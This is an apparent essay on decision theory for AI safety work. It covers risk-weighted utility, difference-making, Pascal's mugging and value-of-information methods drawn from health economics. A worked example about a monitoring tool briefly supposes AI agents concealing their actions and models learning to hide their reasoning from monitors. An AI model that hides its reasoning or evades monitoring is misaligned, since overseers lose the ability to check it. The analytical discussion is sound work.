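Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, imagines a birdwatcher called Sheila who enjoys her hundredth new species as much as her first. She can visit a nature reserve where she is sure to see 49 new species, or another where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The gamble averages 50, but choosing the sure 49 seems perfectly reasonable, and diminishing returns can't explain that choice.

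The philosopher Lara Buchak developed *risk-weighted expected utility* to allow for such preferences. As Buchak (2017) explains in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, the calculation starts from the worst possible outcome and adds each possible improvement on it, multiplied by a weight. In ordinary expected value, the weight is the probability p of getting at least that improvement. In Buchak's theory it is r(p), where r is a function that describes the person's attitude to risk. For a project that gains G with probability p and otherwise loses L,

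score = −L + r(p) × (G + L).

One of Buchak's examples uses r(p) = p². With that function, the safety project scores −100 + 0.2601 × 200, or about −48. This is the average result for someone who runs the project twice, independently, and keeps only the worse outcome. That person gets +100 only if both attempts succeed, which happens 26% of the time.

The project breaks even when r(p) = L/(G + L). If gain and loss are equal, p² must be 0.5, so p must be about 71%. A chance that the work has no effect raises the break-even probability here, which it doesn't do under expected value.

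| Loss per unit of gain | Break-even, expected value | Break-even, p², work always matters | Break-even, p², work matters 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 25% | 50% | 88% |
| 1 | 50% | 71% | 95% |
| 3 | 75% | 87% | 98% |

The last column is so high because p² gives small chances of harm much more weight than equally small chances of good. A 5% chance of the worst outcome gets a weight of almost 10%, while a 5% chance of the best outcome gets 0.25%. If most safety work changes nothing, hardly any of it could pass.

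Squaring is a fairly strong form of caution, but much less caution is enough to reject a near-even project. If r(p) is p raised to the power of 1.03, Sheila only slightly prefers the sure 49 birds, and the 51% project narrowly fails. Anyone who shares her mild preference and applies it to their own effect on the world should turn the project down.

Critics object that people who follow Buchak's theory can pass up sure gains. Buchak argues that no objection, including this one, shows that only expected value maximisers are rational. Even if she is right, caution is only permissible. A person who is neutral about risk is also rational on her theory, so the theory can't show that someone was wrong to take the 51% project.

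### One's own effect or the state of the world

A cautious person also has to decide which risk to be cautious about. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe, and the world is worth 100 units without one and 0 with one. A project has a 0.51% chance of preventing a catastrophe that would otherwise happen, a 0.49% chance of causing one that would not have happened without it, and no effect the rest of the time. The project lowers the total risk from 20% to 19.98%.

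If we apply p² to the project's own effect, it scores about −0.98, so it looks worse than doing nothing. If we apply it to the state of the world instead, the project raises the score from 100 × 0.80² = 64 to 100 × 0.8002² = 64.03, so it looks better than doing nothing. The rise of 0.03 is slightly more than the expected value of 0.02. When there are only two possible outcomes, a person who fears catastrophe should want it to be less likely, however much they dislike risk.

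So the 49% chance of harm counts against the project only for someone who is averse to risk in the difference they personally make. Aversion to risk in how the world turns out can still count against safety work, but only through a different argument that requires at least three possible outcomes.

Pettigrew gives that argument. He compares four futures, measured in years of extremely happy human life:

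| Future | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Middling | 10^11 | About 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1% |
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million |

A donation lowers the risk of extinction by one in 100,000 and makes the other three futures proportionally more likely. Its expected value is about a billion years of extremely happy life.

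Pettigrew then replaces p with p^1.5. He considers this moderate, since it makes an even chance of 100 birds as good as about 35 birds for certain. The weight of the long happy future drops from one in 100,000 to about one in 32 million, and that of the long miserable future rises from one in 10 million to about one in 7 million. The happy future is a hundred times as probable as the miserable one but now has only about a fifth of its weight. As a result, preventing extinction scores worse than doing nothing, and a charity that brought about a painless end to humanity would score best.

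He doesn't ask anyone to fund such a charity, and he is unsure whether to reject his conclusion or one of the premises. In an earlier draft, *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction* (2022), he suggests that AI safety research could itself make a terrible future more likely. Researchers have to imagine the most devastating uses of a technology to guard against them, and in doing so they might write blueprints for people who want to use it that way.

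The result holds across large changes in the probability of extinction, but other changes reverse it. If art, science and other achievements made the long happy future about three times as valuable as Pettigrew assumes, the moderately risk-averse person he describes would again prefer to prevent extinction. That person can also prefer to prevent extinction if the donation makes humanity more likely to do well if it survives, though the improvement must be larger for more risk-averse people.

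Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, give what seems to me the decisive reply.

They argue that a person who fears a long miserable future should work on reducing the dangers that could cause one, such as permanent totalitarianism. Replacing some chance of misery with an equal chance of a happy or middling future is better than replacing it with an equal chance of extinction, whatever one's attitude to risk. They add that people are very unlikely to accept extinction voluntarily, and that violent ways of hastening it could themselves cause lasting misery.

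In AI safety, this kind of caution favours work that makes near misses and seizures of power less likely, but it gives no general reason to do nothing. Pettigrew's draft summarises a 2019 lecture in which Buchak reached a different ranking from his. She ranks preventing extinction above improving the health of people alive today, which she ranks above raising the chance of a wonderful long-term future.

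### Wanting to make the difference oneself

*Difference-making risk aversion* means preferring a higher chance of making a positive difference oneself over a larger expected difference. In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) suspect that this preference explains why many donors choose global health over reducing extinction risk. They argue that it can't come from pure benevolence, because a benevolent person wants the world to go well and doesn't mind who makes that happen.

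Part of their argument uses *stochastic dominance*. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some level. In their example, a coin toss decides how good the world will be. They add a small bonus, set here at 15 units, to one of the outcomes.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Option A | 20 | 10 |
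| Option B | 10 | 35 |

Option A adds 10 units however the coin lands. Option B adds either nothing or 35, which scores 0.25 × 35 = 8.75 under the p² rule. A person who applies the rule to the difference they make therefore chooses A. But A leaves the world at 10 or 20 with equal probability, while B leaves it at 10 or 35, so nobody who cared only about the world would choose A.

The other part of the argument is about groups. Suppose 10,000 people each choose between a sure gain of 1 unit and the 51% gamble on 100. Under the p² rule they all take the sure gain, for a total of 10,000. If they all gambled and the gambles were independent, the total would average 20,000 with a standard deviation of about 10,000, so it would exceed 10,000 about 84% of the time. Even a planner who applied the p² rule to the group's total would prefer the gambles, which score about 14,400, to the 10,000 that the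 group gets when each member applies the rule separately.

If all the gambles turn out the same way, the group has a 51% chance of gaining a million units and a 49% chance of losing a million. The p² score is then about −480,000, and the cautious planner agrees with the cautious individuals. The criticism is therefore weaker in AI safety if people in the field tend to make the same mistakes.

Greaves and colleagues describe a case in which two people each choose between saving two lives, with a slight drawback, and taking a gamble that saves either four lives or none. The gambles always turn out in opposite ways, so if both people gamble, they are certain to save four lives between them. If both choose the safe option, they also save four, but the drawback occurs twice. The pair could avoid this worse outcome by caring about the risk in the difference they make together. But then it is hard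 to explain why the group should stop at two people, and if it includes everyone, they are back to caring about the state of the world.

*Better difference-making views* proposes several repairs. One is to sort each option's outcomes from worst to best before comparing them, so that it no longer matters which outcome goes with which state of the world. In the coin example, this means comparing B's worst outcome with the worst outcome of doing nothing, and B's best outcome with the best outcome of doing nothing. B then adds 10 or 25 and is clearly better than A. But sorting also removes the reason to worry about near-even odds. For the project that cuts the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 19.98%, it leaves a 0.02% chance of an improvement and no chance of harm.

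Greaves and colleagues think some people might have this preference because they want their own lives to be meaningful. That is a legitimate thing to want, though it concerns the worker more than the people the work is for. Snowden (2015) argues that risk aversion is unjustified when a person's preferences are altruistic, but he allows that short-term caution can keep donors motivated to give. A researcher who would quit after five years without visible results has a similar reason to choose a surer project. Expected value already accounts for this, because it includes the later work that would be lost if the researcher quit.

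### Is causing harm worse than failing to help?

Most people think it is worse to push someone into a river than to fail to pull someone out. People who hold this view aren't confused about benevolence, because they think morality also limits what one may do to help. Greaves and colleagues allow for such limits, so their criticism doesn't apply to them.

If harms count w times as much as benefits of the same size, then

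break-even probability = wL / (G + wL).

With equal stakes and harms that count double, the break-even probability of doing good is 2/3, or about 67%. Almost any extra weight on harm rules out near-even work. A project with a 51% chance of doing good fails once the weight on harm, w, exceeds 1.04, and one with a 60% chance fails once w exceeds 1.5.

However, not every loss is a harm the worker causes. If a project crowds out a better one, people miss a benefit they would have had, which is closer to failing to help. Suppose that of the 100 units a project might lose, 70 are missed benefits and 30 are harms it causes. If only those 30 count double, the loss becomes 130 and the break-even probability is 130/230, or about 57%. Many of the harms that aren't missed benefits happen through someone else's choice, such as a developer's decision to release a risky system after it passes a test. People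 who agree that causing harm is worse can still disagree about how much of that harm the test's inventor caused.

A frontier AI company is harder to excuse. The hypothetical company from earlier lowers the total risk of catastrophe by 1 percentage point, because it prevents 6 points of risk from others and adds 5 of its own. If the harm it causes counts double, its net effect is 6 − 10 = −4, and any weight above 1.2 makes the net effect negative. A person can therefore believe that the company lowers the total risk and still think it is wrong to run it.

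Consent may matter more than the general difference between causing harm and failing to help. Pettigrew describes eight roped hikers whose leader must decide, without asking them, whether to attempt a dangerous climb. If she falls, they all fall. Five would take the risk and three wouldn't, and Pettigrew thinks she should turn back. Buchak would explain this with the principle that people who choose for others should assume the most cautious reasonable attitude to risk unless they know otherwise. Mogensen notes that Buchak thinks this principle should especially guide decisions that mainly affect future people. Pettigrew prefers a weaker principle that gives cautious people extra weight but not a veto.

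Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think a duty not to expose people to significant risks of harm without their consent explains the case better. It also explains why a doctor may perform a risky but beneficial operation on a patient who has agreed to it, even without knowing how the patient feels about risk in general. They claim only that the duty fits common intuitions better than giving extra weight to cautious people does, not that the duty exists.

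Hardly anyone affected by advanced AI has consented to the risks, so the duty seems to apply. But if a project lowers each person's chance of dying from 20% to 19.98%, even very cautious people have a reason to agree to it, just as an unconscious patient would have a reason to agree to an operation that improves their odds. This defence works best for research whose main alternative is leaving the existing danger as it is. It is weaker for a company that builds dangerous systems itself, because the people it puts at risk might prefer that nobody built them, and the company can't claim their consent by ignoring that option.

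Future people can't be consulted. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh point out that present choices affect who will exist and how those people will feel about risk, so there may be no fixed set of attitudes to respect. Basing the objection on harm avoids this problem, because a duty not to impose serious harm on future people doesn't depend on their attitudes.

### Tiny chances of vast value

In a *Pascal's mugging*, a stranger promises an enormous amount of good in return for someone's wallet. The promise is almost certainly false, but if the promised good is large enough, handing over the wallet still has the higher expected value. Critics sometimes compare AI safety work to this, and supporters sometimes reply that the comparison fails because the risk of an AI catastrophe is high.

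Thornley's LessWrong post *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* (April 2026) argues that this reply uses the wrong probability, and that what matters is the probability that one's own action makes the difference. In the post's example, God will toss a coin at the end of time to send everyone to heaven or to hell, and a stranger offers to fix the toss in exchange for your wallet. The 50% chance of hell should not make you more willing to pay, because the chance that the stranger can change the result is still minute.

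Thornley thinks this probability is high enough in AI safety, since most readers are within about four acquaintances of presidents and the heads of AI companies. Those connections are a reason to think the chance is higher than one in a trillion trillion, but they don't show how much higher. The sceptical career calculation discussed earlier put the chance at roughly one in 26 million.

A commenter on Thornley's post says that small chances can add up. If 10,000 people's careers each cut the risk by one in 26 million, together they cut it by about one in 2,600. A funder who ignores every probability below one in a million would reject all 10,000 people if they applied one at a time, but might approve a single programme that employed them all.

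Ordinary safety work also acts on small probabilities. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* puts the chance that an engine failure causes a fatal crash on a given flight at no more than one in a million. Any one briefing or training session removes only a small fraction of that risk, yet people admire pilots who prepare carefully and don't think the pilots have been duped. Small probabilities can therefore be worth acting on, although airlines, unlike AI safety researchers, can learn which precautions work from millions of flights a year.

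Wilkinson has defended following expected value even when the probabilities are far smaller. He argues that it seems better to accept a slightly lower chance of success if the prize becomes vastly larger, such as a 99% chance of saving a billion lives instead of a certainty of saving one. If each such step lowers the probability by 1% of its current value, about 2,750 steps reduce a certainty to a one-in-a-trillion chance. Anyone who thinks the final gamble is worse than saving one life for certain has to deny either that every step is an improvement or that a series of improvements must end with something better than the starting point.

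Defenders of discounting can answer that the chain's conclusion is less believable than any of its steps, even if they can't say which step is wrong. It is hard to accept that a stranger can always get the wallet by promising more. But a cutoff also has awkward results. If chances below one in a million count for nothing, it is permissible for a laboratory to run an experiment with a one in two million chance of destroying humanity, however little it would learn.

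Ignoring tiny probabilities doesn't favour avoiding harm. If a project has a tiny chance of preventing a catastrophe and a slightly smaller chance of causing one, a cutoff can remove both, so the project counts as neither good nor bad. Greaves and colleagues add that a cutoff counts against work on extinction only if it applies to the chance that one's own work makes a difference, since the chance of extinction itself isn't tiny. They say applying it that way leads to problems very similar to those of difference-making risk aversion.

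### When a gamble becomes the safer choice

In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2018) looks for a rule that keeps most of what is plausible in expected value without its strangest results. He starts from stochastic dominance, which even very cautious people can accept. On its own, the 51% gamble on 100 units doesn't dominate a sure gain of 1, because the gamble is more likely than the sure gain to end in a loss. But the total value of the world also depends on many things the choice doesn't affect. Tarsney shows that with enough uncertainty about those things, many options with higher expected value become stochastically dominant.

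Suppose the rest of the world's value is independent of the choice and follows a Cauchy distribution, which is very heavy-tailed, with half of its probability within 10,000 units of zero. The total then has about a 50.003% chance of being above zero with the sure gain and a 50.006% chance with the gamble. The gamble also gives a higher chance of exceeding any other total, so anyone who respects stochastic dominance should take it, however much they dislike risk.

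This result depends on the heavy tails. If the background followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10,000, the sure gain would give a better chance than the gamble of avoiding totals more than about two standard deviations below the average. Very bad totals become rare so quickly in a bell curve that a possible loss of 100 units noticeably changes their probability. In a heavy tail, totals 100 units apart are almost equally likely, so the gamble's higher average gives it the better chance of avoiding even very bad totals.

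The background also has to be wide compared with the stake. With a Cauchy background, a gamble that gains or loses a stake S dominates doing nothing only if the middle half of the background's probability extends at least about S / (2(2p − 1)) on either side of the center, where p is the chance of doing good. That is 2.5 times the stake when p is 60%, 25 times when it is 51% and 250 times when it is 50.1%. A one in a trillion chance of 10^15 units also fails to dominate a sure gain of 1 against the background of 10,000, even though its expected value is 1,000, so a person could reasonably turn it down.

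Tarsney's argument therefore strongly supports modest safety projects, whose possible harms are small compared with everything else that might happen in the world. It gives less support to the most ambitious projects. If humanity's whole future is at stake, then for the argument to hold, the uncertainty about everything the work can't affect would have to be many times larger still. That might be true only if a great deal of value depends on what happens elsewhere in the universe.

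## What should be reported, and when is it worth learning more before acting?

Health services often have to choose between treatments before anyone knows which is better, so health economists have spent decades studying decisions with near-even odds. Medical researchers usually ask whether a new treatment's advantage is statistically significant, meaning too large to be a likely result of chance. Claxton (1999), in *The irrelevance of inference*, argued that a health service should choose the treatment with the highest expected net benefit, whether or not its advantage is statistically significant, and that uncertainty matters because it may be a reason to gather more evidence.

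Patients need some treatment now, so a health service that waits for a significant result is choosing to give them the old treatment in the meantime, as *Why health economists do not care about statistical significance?* explains. *Decision curve analysis* gives the example of a statistician choosing between two bus routes, who should take the one that looks better on the data so far and can collect more bus times for the next trip. It also warns that insisting on significance could require studies of millions of people before doctors could use a better way of predicting disease.

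This part of the argument also applies to AI safety. A funder who rejects every project that isn't clearly net positive is choosing what would happen without those projects, which may be worse on average than funding them.

### The treatment most likely to be best

Health economists calculate a treatment's net benefit by multiplying its health gain by what the health service will pay for a unit of health, then subtracting the treatment's cost. To allow for uncertainty, they run a model thousands of times with different plausible inputs and record the share of runs in which each treatment has the highest net benefit. A *cost-effectiveness acceptability curve* plots that share against what the health service will pay for a unit of health. OHE's *25 Years of the Cost Effectiveness Acceptability Curve* credits the idea to the economist van Hout.

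The curve is easy to misread because the treatment most likely to be cost-effective may not have the highest expected net benefit. Suppose a new treatment has the same odds as the unusual research idea discussed earlier. It is worth £3,000 more per patient than the old one in 40% of the model's runs and £1,000 less in the other 60%. The new treatment will probably turn out worse, but on average it is worth £600 more per patient.

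For this reason, Fenwick, Claxton and Sculpher (2001), in *Representing uncertainty*, proposed adding a *frontier*. At each price, the frontier shows the probability of being best only for the treatment with the highest expected net benefit. In the example, it would be 40%, below the old treatment's 60%. Barton, Briggs and Fenwick, in *Optimal Cost Effectiveness Decisions*, agree that the curves can represent uncertainty but shouldn't determine which treatment to choose.

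The probability on a real frontier can also be close to even. *Beyond the cost‐effectiveness acceptability curve* compares seven ways of treating varicose veins. At £20,000 per year of healthy life, a health service would choose the treatment with the highest expected net benefit, even though it had only a 54% chance of being the best of the seven.

*Limitations of acceptability curves for presenting uncertainty in cost-effectiveness analysis* (2007) argues that acceptability curves can't distinguish between very different combinations of cost and effect. Reporting only a 51% chance of net benefit has the same defect.

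AI safety can borrow this decision rule but lacks most of the data needed to apply it. Griffin (2010), in *Dealing with uncertainty in the economic evaluation of health care technologies*, points out that nobody can observe the same patient with and without a treatment at the same time. Trials address this by assigning patients at random, so that the untreated group shows roughly what would have happened to the treated group without treatment. Researchers can't randomly assign an alignment method across many worlds to measure its effect, because they can observe only one.

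Doctors also see whether their patients live or die, while the final outcome of safety work may be decades or billions of years away. Researchers can measure a substitute, such as a model's score on a deception test. Health economists do something similar when they predict patients' quality of life from narrower clinical measures. Griffin says this works only if the narrower measure captures the same information, and that a formula developed on one group of patients may not suit another. A deception score has both problems, since the systems that matter most don't exist yet. The averages therefore have to come mainly from judgement, and people who reject precise probabilities may accept only a range.

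### What would it be worth to know?

The *value of information* is the expected gain from learning something before deciding. If the information is perfect, this is the most that anyone should pay for it. Take the project from the previous section, with a 51% chance of doing 100 units of good and a 49% chance of doing 100 units of harm. Acting now is worth 2. A team that knew the sign first would go ahead only in the good case, which is worth

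0.51 × 100 + 0.49 × 0 = 51.

Perfect information is therefore worth up to 51 − 2 = 49. This equals the 49% chance of doing harm times the 100 units of harm the team would avoid.

Health economists use the same calculation to limit research budgets. *The cost-effectiveness of a theory-based online health behaviour intervention* studied a programme to encourage healthy habits in new university students. Removing all uncertainty about whether to develop and run it was worth £39 per student, or £18.3 million for one year's intake in the UK. Removing all uncertainty about the decision to roll it out was worth only £1.71 per student.

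Real evidence is worth less than perfect information because it is sometimes wrong. Suppose a study gives the right answer with probability a, whether the project is good or bad, and the team acts only if the answer is favourable. With equal stakes S and a chance p of doing good, the expected value is

paS − (1 − p)(1 − a)S = (p + a − 1)S.

Acting now is worth (2p − 1)S, so the study adds (a − p)S when a is greater than p. Otherwise, the study adds nothing and the team should ignore it.

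| Chance of doing good | Value of acting now | Value of perfect information | Value of a study that is right 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 2 | 49 | 24 |
| 60% | 20 | 40 | 15 |
| 90% | 80 | 10 | 0 |

Near-even odds are thus a strong reason to look for evidence, if any exists. For effects over billions of years, perfect information would be enormously valuable. But a study would have to be right more than 51% of the time to improve on a 51% guess, and no forecasting record covers such a long period.

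Waiting for evidence can also mean missing the chance to act. In *Calculating the Expected Net Benefit of Sampling for Survival Data*, Vervaart offers a method for deciding whether to approve a drug now or wait for more complete survival data from ongoing trials. For the 51% project, the study that is right 75% of the time raises the expected value from 2 to 26. Because the team loses so little by not acting now, the study is worth waiting for unless the chance of missing the opportunity exceeds 92%. For a project with a 90% chance of doing good, even a study that is right 95% of the time raises the expected value only from 80 to 85, so waiting is a mistake if the chance of missing the opportunity is 6% or more.

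Learning more before acting is more important when the action can't be undone. Griffin says a health service should count the cost of reversing its decisions, and that its choice to fund a treatment affects the prospects for further research on it. A safety team can't withdraw a dangerous method after publishing it. If the team gives the method to a single developer instead, it can still decide later whether to publish.

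Research itself can also do harm. If the study of the 51% project had a 3% chance of leaking a discovery that did 1,000 units of harm, its expected harm would be 30 units, more than the 24 units it adds. Even a harmless study doesn't improve the decision if the team would go ahead whatever it learned.

### A fuller report

A useful report on a project has to let a reader calculate expected value and see what it depends on. Suppose a team wants to release a free tool that detects when AI agents conceal what they are doing. Its report might begin with the entries that explain what the numbers mean:

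- Effect and horizon: the change in the chance of an AI catastrophe over the next 20 years, in units of one in a million.
- Baseline: developers keep their present monitoring tools, and another group publishes something similar in about three years.
- Shared causes: if models learn to hide their reasoning, this tool fails along with most other monitoring tools.
- Evidence that would change the choice: the team will cancel the release if developers say they would treat a clean result as enough reason to deploy a risky system.

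The team then gives its estimates. It thinks the tool has a 14% chance of helping, a 6% chance of doing harm and an 80% chance of changing nothing. It usually expects a benefit of 20 units if the tool helps, but in one helpful case out of ten the benefit is 100. Harm is usually 10 units, but in one harmful case out of ten, developers trust the tool too much and the harm is 500. So

average benefit = 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 100 = 28,

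average harm = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 500 = 59,

expected value = 0.14 × 28 − 0.06 × 59 = +0.38.

That is a reduction in risk of about one in 2.6 million. Reporting only that the tool was 70% likely to do good if it mattered would have made the project sound much better than it is. With benefits and harms of these sizes, the break-even probability is 68%.

The next table shows how the expected value changes when one estimate moves across the range the team finds plausible and the others stay the same.

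| Entry | Estimate | Plausible range | Expected value across the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of any effect | 20% | 10% to 40% | +0.2 to +0.8 |
| Chance of helping, if there is an effect | 70% | 60% to 80% | −1.4 to +2.1 |
| Typical benefit | 20 | 15 to 25 | −0.3 to +1.0 |
| Extreme benefit | 100 | 50 to 200 | −0.3 to +1.8 |
| Typical harm | 10 | 5 to 20 | +0.7 to −0.2 |
| Extreme harm | 500 | 100 to 1,500 | +2.8 to −5.6 |

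The size of the extreme harm matters most, although that harm occurs in only 0.6% of cases. The project breaks even when the harm is about 560 units, slightly above the team's estimate.

The same figures show what to study first. Suppose the extreme harm is equally likely to be 100 or 900 units. The expected value is +2.8 in the first case and −2.0 in the second. A team that found out which was true would go ahead only in the first case, for an average of about +1.4. The information is therefore worth 1.0 unit, more than twice the expected value of going ahead without it. If the chance of helping is instead equally likely to be 60% or 80%, finding out which is worth about 0.7. Better knowledge of the chance that the tool has any effect is worth nothing for this decision, because the expected value is positive across the whole range, but it would matter to a funder comparing the tool with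 another project.

The team could learn something about the extreme harm with fairly little effort by watching how a few developers respond to clean results from existing tools. Polling colleagues on whether the chance of helping is 70% or 72% would be less useful, even though people usually quote that figure.

Someone outside the team should probably estimate the harms. In the forum discussion that MichaelStJules started, one participant said that people who have spent a lot of time on AI safety, as they had, are probably biased towards believing the work is net positive. A detailed report gives critics specific numbers to dispute, though it doesn't remove that bias.

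### Acting when the odds are near even

A team that can't learn enough beforehand may be able to start small and stop if things go badly. Suppose the first tenth of the 51% project produces evidence that is right 75% of the time, and the team continues only if it is favourable. The first tenth is worth 0.2 and the rest is worth 0.9 × 26 = 23.4, for a total of 23.6, compared with 2 for committing to the whole project at once. If stopping reduces the value by 5 units, the total falls to about 21, because the team stops about half the time.

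Starting small works only if the early results help predict later ones and the team is willing to stop. Setting a review date in advance makes stopping easier. *A Pragmatic Bayesian Adaptive Trial Design Based on the Value of Information* includes such a date in its calculation by counting net benefit up to a decision horizon, such as the time until someone would reconsider the decision. The team could give the monitoring tool to two developers for six months before releasing it to everyone. But some harms appear only at full scale, and a trial with two careful developers may reveal little about how a reckless one would use the tool.

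Limiting the worst outcome can raise expected value more than improving the odds. Suppose the team gives the tool only to developers who promise to run a separate safety check before every release. This lowers the extreme harm from 500 to 200, and because fewer developers use the tool, it also lowers the typical benefit from 20 to 18. The expected value rises from +0.38 to

0.14 × 26.2 − 0.06 × 29 = +1.9.

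Raising the chance of helping from 70% to 75% without that condition would achieve less, at +1.25. The team has to be able to enforce the condition, because a determined developer may ignore a promise.

Diversification mainly makes the result less variable. A funder who splits the money equally between two independent half-sized versions of the 51% project still has an expected value of 2, but the chance of losing the full 100 units falls from 49% to 24%. Splitting the money reduces this risk only if the projects would fail for different reasons. Diversification raises expected value if the funder can later move money from the projects that do badly to those that do well.

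### Does building knowledge and talent escape the problem?

Some funders respond to near-even odds by supporting the field as a whole instead of particular projects. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, who found AI projects nearly as likely to do harm as good, explained this choice in a comment on Linchuan Zhang's *The motivated reasoning critique of effective altruism* (2021). Other commenters thought that estimates of a project's value are almost always favourable. Muehlhauser replied that this hadn't been his experience, and that his doubts had led him to do almost entirely "meta" work, such as "creating knowledge and talent pipelines".

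This doesn't avoid the problem by itself, because people and knowledge affect the world through the work they lead to. If a training programme produces one more researcher, who then carries out the 51% project, the programme is worth +2 and has the same 49% chance of doing harm. Producing a hundred such researchers multiplies both the possible harm and the possible good.

The advantage of training people is that they can decide later, when they may know more. If the new researcher first looks for evidence that is right 75% of the time, the expected value rises from 2 to 26. But if the programme teaches people to follow a fashionable approach that has only a 45% chance of helping, each graduate's expected value is −10. The value of a talent programme therefore depends heavily on whether its graduates learn good judgement and remain free to change their approach.

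*The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026) is the most detailed recent argument for such programmes. Bergal works at Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, on a team that gave away more than $150 million in 2025. In 2023 the team surveyed 329 people who worked, or seemed likely to work, on reducing global catastrophic risks. When asked for the four main influences on their careers, 60% named a programme or organisation that the team was funding. University groups were the most common, at 25%.

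As Bergal acknowledges, the team found its respondents partly through the programmes it was evaluating, and respondents may have thought of those programmes because the programmes' funder was asking. The survey is reasonable evidence that the programmes change careers, but much weaker evidence that those careers do good, because it would have given the same 60% even if half of the respondents were doing harm.

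Bergal also says the work can backfire by misrepresenting important ideas to a wide audience, putting off people who would have been sympathetic, or giving power to people who make the field worse. She mentions Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and a major donor to related causes. Her best guess is that the field's work has still been very positive on balance, but she gives no figures and says her argument rests on an overall impression.

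A training programme could also do harm if its graduates go on to make AI more powerful. Suppose a programme trains 80 people, of whom 60 join the 500 who work on alignment in the earlier example and 20 join the 50,000 who work on capabilities. Alignment gains 12% more people and capabilities 0.04%. If the graduates are average workers, the programme does net harm only if a given percentage increase in capabilities work does more than 300 times as much harm as the same increase in alignment work does good. This is reassuring about ordinary graduates, but one who founds a frontier company could have a larger effect than all the others combined.

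Training also takes time. One reader of Bergal's post guessed that perhaps half of the people who start on AI safety in the next year will never catch up with AI systems' ability to do research. Another reader replied that little of the field's impact comes from research, and according to another reply, many people do useful work within a year of getting involved. If AI does take over most research, programmes for people who work on policy or public communication will keep their value longer than programmes for junior researchers.

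There is a stronger case that research has better than near-even odds of net benefit when it helps people choose between projects, because one finding can improve many decisions. If 100 projects like the 51% project all depend on whether safety work speeds up AI, a single study that is right 75% of the time adds 24 units of expected value to each, or 2,400 in total. The study would be worth doing even if its other effects added up to an expected loss of several hundred units. To get this benefit, the funder has to find a question that researchers can answer with that accuracy, and then stop funding the projects that the answer counts against.
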